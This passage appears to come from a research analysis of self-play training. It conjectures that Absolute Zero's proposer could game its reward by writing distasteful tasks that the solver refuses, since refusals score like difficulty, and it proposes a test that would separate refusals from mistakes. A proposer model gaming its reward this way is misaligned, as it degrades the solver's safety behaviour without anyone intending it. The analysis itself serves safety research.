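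Absolute Zero's rewards would let a proposer earn as much from tasks the solver refuses as from tasks it finds difficult. Suppose a solver can do a task perfectly but refuses in six of eight attempts. The pass rate is 0.25, so the proposer earns 0.75, as it would for a difficult task with the same pass rate. In the solver's own training, a refusal earns −1 and a correct answer earns 1, so refusals become rarer. The proposer's reward for such tasks then falls, and it can keep its reward up by writing more distasteful ones. It needs no long-term goal to do this, because each task earns its reward immediately.

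A measured-gain reward would produce the same incentive only if the student was reluctant to do the test tasks. This is unlikely in SOAR, which tests the student on competition maths problems. It would be more plausible if the test included requests that safety training had taught the student to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues limit what Absolute Zero's proposer can write, but not enough to rule this out. For example, they ban modules for running other programs, which excludes some code that resembles malware. But they don't restrict the message that accompanies an induction task, so the proposer could describe a harmless program as part of an attack.

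Shao and colleagues report that safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. This makes the conjecture a less likely explanation for their results, although a solver might also refuse tasks that aren't explicitly harmful. Their safety scores don't test the conjecture directly, because they don't show why the solver failed the proposer's tasks. A direct test would separate the solver's refusals from its mistakes and check whether the tasks it refused became more common as the proposer trained.
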